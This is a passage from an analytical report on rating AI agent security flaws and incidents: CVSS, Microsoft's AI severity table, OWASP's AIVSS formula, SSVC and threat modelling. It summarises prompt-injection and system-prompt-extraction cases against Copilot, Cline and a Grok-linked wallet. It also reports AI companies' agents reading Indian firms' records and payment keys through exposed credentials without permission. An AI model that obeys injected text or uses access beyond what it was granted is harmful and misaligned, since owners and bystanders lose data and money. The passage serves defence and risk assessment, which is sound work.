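The third difficulty is that a CVE number and its score normally belong to one product, while weaknesses in agents often affect many. Agent data injection worked on at least six products from several companies. Scoring each product separately would make the shared weakness look like unrelated mistakes, but a single score could not reflect the differences in their permissions and approval prompts.

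CWE, a separate catalogue of software weakness types, could in principle connect such cases, but the labels vary even among Copilot vulnerabilities. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general entry for injection (CWE-74), SearchLeak under command injection (CWE-77) and CVE-2026-24307 under faulty checking of input types (CWE-1287). The catalogue has a specific entry for prompt injection into language models, CWE-1427, but none of these records uses it, so a count of prompt injections based on that entry would miss all three.

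### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft also labels the severity of its flaws in words, based on a separate classification that it introduced for AI systems in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* says that the ability to insert text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft also excluded manipulated answers that only the attacker sees.

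The current version of Microsoft's classification rates prompt injection by what the attacker can do to somebody else. An injection is "Critical" if it can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on their behalf, without any user interaction. If the same attack needs one or more clicks, it is "Important", the next level down.

This is easier to apply than CVSS because it depends on who is harmed and whether the victim has to act, both of which a researcher can demonstrate. But it describes prompt injection as the insertion of instructions, so it doesn't clearly cover forged data such as a fake sender's name, which contains no instruction. Microsoft could still class forged data as an input perturbation, an altered input that makes the model produce a wrong result, and the table gives the same two levels for that.

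Microsoft's labels on real flaws don't follow its table closely. SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24301 both require user interaction, which would make them Important, but Microsoft labelled them Critical. STAR Labs also shows a Critical label for CVE-2026-24299, alongside its medium CVSS score of 5.3. Microsoft calls the table a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but ease of exploitation can hardly explain a higher label for CVE-2026-24299, because Microsoft rated its attack complexity as high.

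The same flaw may therefore be labelled both "medium" and "critical", and neither is a misprint. One label is the CVSS band, which comes from the formula, and Microsoft decides the other itself.

### Copilot findings that Microsoft declined

Early in 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities, according to the security company TecnetOne. Russell used both direct and indirect prompt injection to make Copilot reveal its system prompt. He got forbidden file types past the upload filter by encoding them as plain text, which Copilot could then turn back into files. He also ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux system.

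Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to a quote on HackingPassion, a personal blog. Microsoft argued that the effects stayed within the user's own session. Russell had not reached anyone else's data or gained privileges he wasn't supposed to have. Running a command in an isolated system isn't a break-in if the system exists to run commands.

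Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. He argued that if one assistant can refuse them, Copilot's behaviour can't be an unavoidable limitation of language models, and Microsoft should be able to check its inputs better. The comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could do more, but it doesn't show that accepting the inputs harms anyone, which Microsoft's rule requires.

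Microsoft listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability in 2023, but its current table explicitly excludes it. According to TecnetOne, OWASP takes a similar view but holds that a leak matters if the prompt contains secrets or if the product relies on the prompt to enforce its security rules. This seems right, because putting a password in a system prompt is a mistake even if nobody extracts it.

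Microsoft's rule is reasonable for deciding which reports need an urgent fix, but it bases severity on what each finding achieves alone. EchoLeak combined several gaps in Copilot's checks, some of which would have looked minor if reported separately. Russell's indirect injection may be similar. It revealed only a system prompt, but it also showed that text in a document could control Copilot, which is the second step in a theft.

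A related question is where the vendor's responsibility ends. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that an attacker could put instructions for the coding assistant in a filename. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because the Workspace Trust feature should prevent it. Workspace Trust asks programmers whether they trust a folder before the editor lets files in it do anything risky. This leaves the decision to programmers, who may have no reason to suspect a filename.

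Microsoft assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, so a finding it declines will usually have neither a number nor a score. These refusals also affect what researchers look for. In late 2024 Microsoft offered between $100 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, but only for reports that demonstrated a qualifying effect on security. Counts of Copilot vulnerabilities therefore include only the findings that met Microsoft's rule.

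### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP designed AIVSS, a severity score for agents, to account for permissions, which CVSS ignores. Version 0.8, from March 2026, starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP warns against starting from a version 3.1 score, which makes Microsoft's published scores for the Copilot leaks unsuitable because they use that version.

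The scorer rates the agent on ten factors, giving each a 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The table shows the ratings for two invented versions of Ana's assistant. The limited version reads new mail and writes summaries, while the powerful one also searches her mailbox, sends replies and pays invoices without asking.

| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Limited | Powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
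| Autonomy | Acts on live systems without a person's approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot between runs, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
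| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory between sessions | 0 | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or accounts as it runs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Belongs to a complex group of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or write and run code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.0** | **6.5** |

The rest of the calculation needs two multipliers. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that somebody has tested. The full equation is:

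AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The agent's abilities thus fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Suppose that a prompt-injection flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, that researchers have demonstrated it and that neither assistant has safeguards:

- Limited assistant: 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.20 × 0.97 = 6.8, which is medium
- Powerful assistant: 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 8.5, which is high

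With strong safeguards, the powerful assistant would score 8.5 × 0.67 = 5.7, below the limited assistant without them. That ranking could be correct, such as if Ana's mail server blocked every message to a stranger. But no measurements support the 0.67. OWASP describes it as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, to be adjusted once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

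Ana can use the two results to decide what to change. OWASP advises that when most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, the owner should restrict the agent instead of only patching the flaw. CVSS base scores are the same for both assistants, so Ana can't use them to make this decision.

#### Where the equation misleads

A real scorer might not give both assistants the same 6.0, because OWASP tells scorers to include damage to every system the agent can reach when they calculate the CVSS score. Broad permissions then raise both the CVSS score and the tools factor, so the permissions count twice.

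The equation also separates agents least when the flaw is most severe. If the CVSS score is 9.4, the equation can add at most 0.6 points, and the two assistants score 9.5 and 9.8. OWASP's ten worked examples also cluster near the top of the scale. Seven are critical and three high under AIVSS, compared with three critical, three high, three medium and one low under CVSS alone. The AIVSS scores are high partly because all ten examples assume no effective safeguards.

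In one of the examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant with no external tools into giving inaccurate answers. The vulnerability has a CVSS score of 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1, which is high. The increase comes mostly from traits that many chatbots share, such as working in plain language, varying between runs and being hard to inspect. A company with 50 chatbots could therefore get 50 high scores, which would not help it prioritize among them.

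Because of the threat multiplier, a demonstrated flaw scores almost as high as one that criminals are using. The powerful assistant scores 7.3 if the flaw is theoretical, 8.5 if it has been demonstrated and 8.6 if criminals are using it. OWASP's reasons are that an injection is ordinary text, which anyone can reuse, and that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published description into a working attack.

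Cline's case supports this reasoning, because the attacker copied a researcher's wording almost exactly, but the Copilot cases don't, because Microsoft fixed the flaws before the descriptions appeared. A single value for all demonstrated flaws can't reflect this difference. Also, 0.1 points is very little to add for proof of an actual theft.

#### Arithmetic on ranks

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, which means they rank flaws but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. The step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore advises against averaging scores or using decimals to rank two flaws in the same band. It still considers a difference that crosses bands, such as 6.8 against 7.2, meaningful.

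This warning applies to arithmetic on finished scores, but the equation does the same kind of arithmetic to produce them. "None", "partial" and "full" are also ranks. Adding them assumes that partial autonomy counts exactly half as much as full autonomy, and that full autonomy counts as much as full opacity. No evidence in the document supports either assumption.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the order of two scores. For example, suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 6.0. The first agent has full ratings for autonomy, tools, language and context and zeros elsewhere, which sum to 4.0. The second has partial ratings on nine factors, which sum to 4.5. The first scores 7.6 and the second 7.7. If OWASP had set "partial" at 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would keep the ratings in the same order, the first agent would still score 7.6 but the second would score 6.9.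 The second agent would then rank below the first and move from high to medium severity, although neither agent has changed.

So the choice of 0.5 can also affect which severity band a vulnerability falls into. CVSS 3.1 has much the same problem because it multiplies numbers that stand for ranked answers. Version 4.0 has less of this problem because experts ranked whole combinations of answers, but AIVSS puts the result of that ranking back into a formula.

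The ten ratings are still worth filling in, because a record that Ana's assistant has full autonomy, powerful tools and a long-term memory is more informative than the resulting score of 8.5.

### Deciding urgency without a score

An owner often needs to know only whether to act on a flaw today, this month or not at all, rather than its severity to one decimal place. OWASP's team is working on a companion to AIVSS that uses a decision tree instead of an equation.

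The simplest test of urgency is whether attackers are already using the flaw. The US agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and in 2021 it ordered federal civilian agencies to fix everything on the list by set deadlines. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The Langflow flaw qualified because attackers were using it to break into servers and a patch was available.

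Many attacks on agents don't meet these conditions. The theft from Grok's wallet was real, but it happened because Bankr had removed a block from its own service, so other owners had nothing to patch. Agent data injection had no known fix in July 2026, so it would be hard to list even if criminals started using it. A flaw's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

FIRST also publishes EPSS, a forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 it gave EchoLeak 7.2%, higher than about 94% of all flaws, according to GCVE. But Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak 18 months earlier, and customers have no old copies of the service for attackers to exploit. EPSS may work well for installed software, but for a hosted service the owner should first check whether the flaw still exists.

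#### The SSVC decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, replaces the score with a series of questions. CISA's version has four. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to exploit it? Could an attacker automate the attack against many targets? Does the attack give partial or total control of the system or the information on it? How much would a failure harm the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

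CISA publishes its answers to the first three for many flaws, including three of the Copilot leaks.

| Flaw | Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | Yes | Total |
| CVE-2026-24299 | None | No | Total |
| SearchLeak | None | No | Partial |

The answers still involve judgement. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that CISA first rated that flaw's impact as partial and later changed it to total. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* lists SearchLeak's impact as partial, although Microsoft gave both flaws the same ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The disagreement is at least visible here, whereas a CVSS score would hide it in a single number.

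The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw with routine updates, and "Track*" means also watching it closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. With CISA's answers for EchoLeak, the decision is "Track" for an organisation where a failure would do low or medium harm, and "Attend" where it would do high harm. If attackers had been exploiting EchoLeak, the decision would be "Attend" for low harm and "Act" for medium or high harm. Evidence of a real attack changes the decision at every level of harm, but it barely changes the AIVSS score.

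Like CVSS, SSVC can't record that an attack works only once in 200 tries, because its "automatable" value is either yes or no. This matters less when the result is a deadline for a fix, because an attacker who can send 10,000 emails automatically doesn't need a high success rate.

Only the owner can judge the harm, which for Ana depends on what is in her mailbox and what she has allowed the assistant to do with it. If the flaw is in a hosted assistant, she can't patch it herself, however urgent it is. Until the vendor fixes it, she can turn off the assistant's access to old mail or its ability to send messages.

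## Judging the severity of a reported incident

The severity of an incident depends on what happened, which a reader usually has to work out from news reports, official warnings and company statements. CVSS and AIVSS scores don't measure this because they rate flaws, and a flaw can score 9.3 without ever hurting anyone.

An advisory's severity rating mainly tells organisations how urgently to protect themselves, so it can be high even when the harm so far is limited. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's Computer Emergency Response Team, issued a "critical" advisory about AI agents that had got into Indian organisations' systems without permission. A senior official then told The Indian Express that the damage was relatively limited.

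### Four kinds of incident

People use the phrase "AI agent incident" for at least four different kinds of event.

In a hijacking, an outsider makes an agent act against its owner. The theft from Grok's wallet is an example, and the attack on Cline very probably is too.

Criminals can also use agents to attack people who may not use AI at all. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise reported in September 2026. AI agents exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, and compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in, though the campaign didn't gain that level of control over most of its victims' networks.

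Sometimes an agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. Several AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had done this. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* lists breaches at the company Hugging Face, in the Australian government and on some US government sites.

Finally, an attacker can exploit an ordinary flaw in an AI product without influencing any model, as happened with Langflow and Flowise.

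Each kind of incident has its own remedies. Better resistance to prompt injection might have prevented the loss of Grok's tokens, but it would not have protected the schools and companies with vulnerable print software. Ana could stop using her assistant and still lose data to a criminal's or a laboratory's agent. A combined count of all four kinds can also rise sharply while hijackings stay rare.

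Some incidents belong to more than one kind. The Nx malware was mostly ordinary theft, but it also sent instructions to the victims' coding assistants, which makes it partly a hijacking.

### Seven questions for any report

1. Who acted, and on whose orders?
2. What evidence is there, and who has checked it?
3. What harm occurred, as opposed to what could have occurred?
4. How many people or systems did it affect?
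5. Could somebody repeat it at scale?
6. Has anyone reversed the harm?
7. What does the source gain from the story?

The number of articles about an incident is a poor measure of the evidence for it. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026), Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* (2026) and NDTV all give much the same account of the Indian cases, but they took it from one advisory, so they count as a single source.

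The security researcher Shubham Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, asks how likely a flaw is to lead to mass compromise and how easy it is to exploit. An attack that needs a request or two is much more worrying than one that needs 100 gigabytes of traffic and some luck. His team found a flaw in Java in September 2026 but set it aside because it affected few types of chip and was awkward to exploit. Others later publicised it widely. Shah worries that defenders who keep giving up their weekends for impractical flaws will respond more slowly to a serious one. He was writing about ordinary software, but his two questions apply just as well to attacks on agents.

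The last question matters because almost everyone who reports an incident has an interest in how it looks. Security companies benefit if an attack seems dangerous, because they sell protection, while the company that was attacked benefits if the harm seems small. The developers of the database program SQLite complain that some hackers earn rewards according to the number and severity of the CVEs they write. Such a motive is a reason to look for evidence from someone who doesn't share it, though it doesn't make the claim false.

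The table applies the questions to three cases. The column for India covers only the agents that exceeded their authority.

| Question | Cline | Grok and Bankrbot | CERT-In's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Very probably a hijacking | Hijacking | Agents exceeding their authority |
| Who acted? | An unknown outsider, perhaps a bug bounty hunter | An outsider who later returned most of the money | Agents under test at AI companies |
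| What evidence, and who checked it? | The hostile issue and the release are public, and SafeDep compared the files. No public log shows the agent obeying | The transfer is on a public blockchain and Bankr confirmed the injection. The original post is gone | The AI companies' own disclosures and a preliminary assessment by CERT-In |
| What harm occurred? | Users got a harmless program they hadn't asked for | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 left the wallet | Agents read business records, including personal data |
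| What could have occurred? | Theft of users' passwords | A permanent loss of the full amount | Fraud by anyone hostile who found the same keys |
| How many affected? | About 4,000 downloads, number of computers unknown | One wallet | "Several" organisations, number of records unknown |
| Repeatable at scale? | Yes, on projects with a similar setup | Yes, wherever a bot obeys another agent's public replies | Yes, wherever organisations leave keys exposed |
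| Reversed? | Cline withdrew the release after eight hours, but users had to remove the extra program | About 80% of the money came back | Owners can change the keys, but nobody can undo the reading |
| What does the source gain? | Cline looks better if no data leaked, and researchers gain attention | Bankr looks better if the refund gets the attention | The AI companies get credit for owning up, and the government has reason to reassure people |

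The Cline figure of 4,000 counts downloads, which only roughly indicate how many machines received the package. Automated systems inflate the count, but it can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and distribute its own copy to all its programmers. It would also be wrong to call the machines compromised, since the extra program did no harm.

### The Indian cases

The agents belonged to AI companies and were doing research and evaluation work on the internet. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports, quoting the advisory, that the agents read records using credentials exposed in application settings, public code and overly permissive cloud accounts. They also obtained payment keys stored as plain text. In separate operations, they found and used the same exposed credential again.

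CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the victims. The official who spoke to The Indian Express named OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had responded to the newspaper by the time it published. The newspaper describes two cases. In one, agents working with an American company's data reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida, near Delhi, that worked for the company. In the other, agents found an organisation's passwords in plain text.

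The official called the damage limited because the AI companies had noticed the activity and told the government in time. The early warning may well have limited misuse of the data. But the agents had already read the records, and outsiders can't check how limited the damage was without knowing how many records the agents read.

The advisory's "critical" rating also covers attacks by criminals who used freely available AI hacking tools on Indian companies to make money. According to Aryan, these attacks did damage in a few hours instead of a few days, and the criminals returned to victims who had only partly fixed the problem. A headline that applies "critical" only to the laboratories' agents therefore leaves out attacks that may have been part of the reason, or even the main reason, for CERT-In's rating.

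### Incidents and hazards

The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The theft from Grok's wallet is an incident because somebody actually took the tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* calls "a clear harm to property". In April 2026, CERT-In issued a general warning about attackers using AI. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) states that the warning reported no specific incidents, so under the definitions it is at most a hazard. A staged attack such as EchoLeak is also a hazard, unless a criminal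 has used the same flaw.

Whether an event is classed as an incident or a hazard doesn't depend on the amount of harm or on whether the victim got the money back. Thefts of $10 and $10 million are both incidents, while a flaw that could have emptied every mailbox in a country is a hazard until somebody uses it. The OECD's entry on Grok's wallet doesn't mention the refund, and it gives the loss as $150,000 to $200,000 in one place and $155,000 to $180,000 in another.

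The labels also depend on who applies them. The OECD's monitor uses AI-generated text, which attributed harm to SearchLeak and Zscaler's fake documentation, although nobody had shown any. The definitions are sound, but a count of the monitor's incidents will include some events that are only hazards.

### Reports that overstate what happened

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. PromptLock used an open language model to write scripts for finding, copying and encrypting files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and had not seen it in an attack. Headlines still presented it as a new criminal weapon. Researchers at New York University then explained that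 they had built PromptLock as a prototype for a study and uploaded it during testing.

The program and the technique were real, but no criminal was involved and nobody was attacked. A file on VirusTotal is even weaker evidence than a planted payload, because nobody has put it where it could do harm.

Lists of cases can mislead in a similar way. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a January 2026 paper by Bruce Schneier and other security researchers, argues that prompt injections have become a form of malware that works in stages. It counts at least 21 documented attacks that go through four or more of these stages. But "documented" means only that somebody has described the attack, because the collection the paper draws on mixes research studies with real incidents. Reporting the figure as 21 real-world attacks would wrongly count researchers' demonstrations as crimes.

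A claim can also lose its qualifications within a single article. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) covers a breach that Spain's data protection agency was still investigating. In the article's summary for search engines, an AI agent "allegedly" logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The summary for social media leaves out "allegedly" and attributes the account to the regulators, which makes it sound much more like a finding.

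#### Invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, someone published a batch of advisories in a newly created GitHub repository, many of them about serious flaws in SQLite. The flaws had CVE numbers, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave some of them critical scores. The software company Red Hat gave one flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 a day later.

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog checked six SQLite vulnerability advisories. JFrog compared each advisory with SQLite's source code and ran its sample attack on the real program. Some advisories blamed functions that didn't exist in the version they named, and one cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines. None of the attacks caused a crash. JFrog then looked at all 55 advisories from the same GitHub account and concluded that 54 were entirely made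 up and one described a real bug.

Berger also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, which flagged them as AI-written. This is weaker evidence than the missing code, because such detectors make mistakes and a real flaw can have an AI-written description. One post in a SQLite forum thread (SQLite, 2026) reports that the software company SUSE had the AI model Claude examine many of the CVEs, and that Claude also judged them fabricated.

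The advisories got through because nobody had to reproduce the flaws. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, accepts reports through a public form. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE and most similar bodies rely on an honour system when they assign numbers to flaws in other people's software. They often lack the money and equipment to check each claim. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, a day after JFrog published its analysis.

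A CVE number with a score of 9.8 therefore doesn't prove that the flaw exists, let alone that anyone has exploited it. Berger suggests checking whether the software's developers mention the flaw and whether there is a record of a fix. Both checks take a few minutes and need little technical skill.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Errors in the opposite direction are harder to find, because there is no article to correct. One cause is the silent fix, in which a company repairs a flaw without announcing it. This is easy with a hosted assistant because customers have nothing to install. Microsoft announced its fixes for the Copilot leaks. If it hadn't, customers would have had no reason to search their records for earlier thefts.

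Nobody can count silent fixes directly, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in other people's software, shows how far findings can outnumber public records. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings, of which 126 had led to published CVEs. The rest could be false alarms, flaws still awaiting repair or flaws that developers fixed quietly. One of the 126 is confirmed to have been exploited. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, tracks exploitation by CVE number, so that figure would leave out any attack on a flaw without a number.

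Official lists miss attacks too. VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable servers to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against these servers. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities included only 12 of them. Two of the missing flaws were in Langflow, and attackers used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

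The other cause is that victims don't notice. None of the Indian organisations detected the agents, and in every disclosed case the AI company found the access during an internal review. The problem probably looks somewhat worse than it is because of how the cases came to light. According to NDTV, Indian organisations must report incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, so an organisation that caught an agent would have reported it itself and might not appear among the voluntary disclosures. Even so, these victims missed the access, and a criminal using the same keys would not have told them about it as the AI companies did.

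### The dispute over low incident counts

OWASP's August 2026 list combines these two errors. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said its contributors tested their expertise against thousands of real incidents this time (OWASP, 2026). Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third edition in a row, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. Misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people act on, ranks only seventh, although it is among the most common causes of recorded incidents. Practitioners' opinions and the incident data matched closely on leaks of sensitive information, which rank second.

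#### Strong defence

OWASP explains the low counts by saying that companies work hard to stop injections, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security company Invicti, goes further and concludes from the low counts that the defences are working.

Models rarely obeyed the crude payloads that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web. But Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat most of the published defences they tested, so defences can't be the main reason skilled attackers have so few recorded successes.

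Weakly defended agents are a better test, because they would be compromised quickly and often if criminals were attacking agents constantly and only good defences were stopping them. Cline's agent accepted text from anyone with a GitHub account for 37 days before the known hostile issue appeared, and the attacker copied that issue from a researcher's public tests. This is only one case, but it suggests that criminals are not attacking agents constantly.

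The explanation also has a logical weakness, because it means the count can't test the ranking. A high count would have justified ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP argues that a low count is compatible with that ranking too. The number of serious attempts that companies blocked would test the explanation, and a company that spends heavily on defence ought to have records of them.

#### Poor detection

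A hijacked agent can be hard to notice because its actions look normal in most logs and it may still finish the user's task, as GPT-5 usually did in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The Indian organisations also failed to notice the agents that accessed their systems, although those agents used exposed keys and no prompt injection was involved.

The databases may also list some injections under other categories. Prompt injection is a method of attack and a leak of sensitive information is a result, so an analyst could reasonably file an injection that stole Ana's mail under either. QuillAudits seems to have listed the Bankr theft under stolen private keys. Such labelling could explain part of the difference between the first and second entries in OWASP's list, though how much depends on how its contributors labelled their incidents.

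Misinformation is much easier to notice than prompt injection. A customer who gets a wrong answer can see it and complain, and the error can happen without an attacker who would want to hide it. Incident databases will therefore contain more reports of misinformation than of injection, even if the two do equal harm.

Poor detection is a risky explanation because it can account for any lack of evidence, but it can be tested. Moore put fake secrets in prompts and waited for thieves to use them. Researchers could similarly put false bank details in mailboxes that real assistants read, with a different set for each mailbox.

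#### Easier routes

Criminals have many ways to make money besides attacking AI agents. Garrity counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. A third were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress add-ons. Only 28 were in AI products. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists Langflow, Flowise, Ollama and OpenClaw among these products. Garrity notes that such products are often easy targets for attackers who want to run their own code, and an attacker who can take over the server doesn't need to manipulate the model.

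The PaperCut campaign and the Indian cases also fit this explanation, because the attackers and the stray agents used old weaknesses, such as flawed print software and passwords left in public code. An attacker who can break into 395 organisations through such weaknesses has little reason to target Ana's assistant.

This explains why few people bother to develop injections into thefts. It doesn't explain everything, because a simple injection takes almost no effort to try. The Cline attacker's first step, for example, took a couple of sentences.

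#### Few agents worth attacking

An attacker gains very little from an agent that can only summarise web pages. The attacks on Cline and Grok both exploited unusually valuable access. Cline provided a route to the credentials for publishing a popular program, and Grok had control of a wallet. If many agents had such permissions, more attacks of this type would probably have come to light, since unauthorised releases and blockchain transfers are hard to hide.

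This explanation will weaken as owners give their agents more to do. OWASP's list already reflects that concern. Practitioners moved excessive agency, which covers agents with more tools or freedom than they need, from sixth place to third. Coding agents with command-line access are already common, at least among Forever Security's customers.

#### How far the count can settle it

These explanations can all be true at once, because each concerns a different step between an attack and a database entry. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers hijack 1,000 agents in a year. Owners notice 5% of the hijackings and publish a fifth of those they notice, and analysts file half of the published cases under prompt injection. The database gains 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 prompt injection cases. Now suppose attackers hijack only 20 agents, owners notice half of the hijackings and publish half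 of those, and analysts file all of the published cases under prompt injection. The database again gains 5 cases, although the first scenario had 50 times as many hijackings.

The evidence so far suggests that serious attempts are few because attackers have easier routes and there are few valuable targets. Detection is poor, so the true number of attempts is probably higher than the recorded one, perhaps much higher. Strong defence is the least supported explanation for the absence of skilled attackers, although it is the one OWASP chose.

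Putting injection first in OWASP's list can still be sensible advice about where to spend effort. OWASP recommends that developers assume an injection will eventually succeed and limit what the model can do when it does. That recommendation is sound under all the explanations. But the ranking is a judgement by practitioners and doesn't show that injection is the most frequent cause of harm.

### What a base rate adds

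A count of bad events is hard to interpret without a base rate, which is the frequency of something in a whole group. For example, a flaw that AI helped to find seems, so far, about as likely to be exploited as any other. Garrity's report confirms exploitation of 14 out of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, and gives a figure of 1.4% for all flaws over the same six months. Taken alone, the count of 14 would support the fear, common in 2026, that AI would find flaws that attackers would then exploit.

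The two rates are only roughly comparable. The 1.3% is a share of one fixed group of flaws, while the 1.4% divides the 495 flaws that became known as exploited in those months, many of them years old, by the number of new flaws published in the same months, which must have been about 35,000. According to VulnCheck's full report, evidence of exploitation for 148 of the 495 flaws (30%) came more than a year after publication. Many of the AI-discovered flaws are probably newer than that, so their rate may still rise. The 1.3% is also based on only 14 cases, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

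A base rate can fall without anyone becoming safer. Garrity's overall ratio of exploited to published flaws dropped from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% over the previous six months, because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Invented CVEs lower the ratio further, since they add to the total and nobody can exploit them. The 54 known ones are too few to matter among 35,000, but nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed.

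The 28 exploited flaws in AI products also need a base rate. They make up 5.7% of the 495, but this share doesn't show whether AI products are riskier than other software. To judge that, one would have to divide the 28 by the number of known flaws in AI products or by the number of servers running them.

For prompt injection, we don't know how many agents read strangers' text and have permissions an attacker would want. Two hijackings in a year, counting the probable one at Cline, would be alarming among a few hundred agents that control wallets or can publish software. The risk would be very small among several million office assistants like Ana's, even if the true number of hijackings were a hundred times higher.

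## Building a threat model for a deployed agent

Nobody knows how often criminals try to hijack agents, but an owner still has to decide what an agent may read and do. A threat model helps with that decision by describing who might attack the agent, what they want, and what they can see, reach and spend. One page is enough for an assistant like Ana's, which reads the agency's mail, searches the mailbox and sends replies.

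### What goes on the page

Ana should begin by listing everything the assistant reads and who can write to each source. Anyone can email her, send her a calendar invitation or fill in the enquiry form on her website. The list should also include the descriptions of any add-on tools and the assistant's memory, since text from an email can end up in memory. A source is untrusted if even one stranger can put text in it.

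Ana then lists what the assistant can do and on whose authority. Zhu and Cai suggest asking which changes a system may start and whose authorisation it needs. She could easily overlook authorisation, because the assistant logs in as her and her mail server accepts whatever it sends. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there.

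An agent's permissions can also reach further than its owner realises. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, gives an invented example. A company lets an agent approve purchases, gives it broad access to finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents trust its output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

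Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Ana's list should therefore include what other systems do with the assistant's output, since that created the danger for both Cline and Grok. She should also redo the list whenever she connects another account.

Attackers differ in what they want from Ana's mailbox and in the resources they have. A fraudster wants bank details and can set up a copy of the assistant to practise on. A rejected tenant might want to delete a rival's application, but has only one email account and one evening. The people who lose most may be Ana's landlords, who never agreed to her using the assistant. Zhu and Cai distinguish such people from the person who delegates authority, because people like the landlords can suffer the consequences without having had any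 say.

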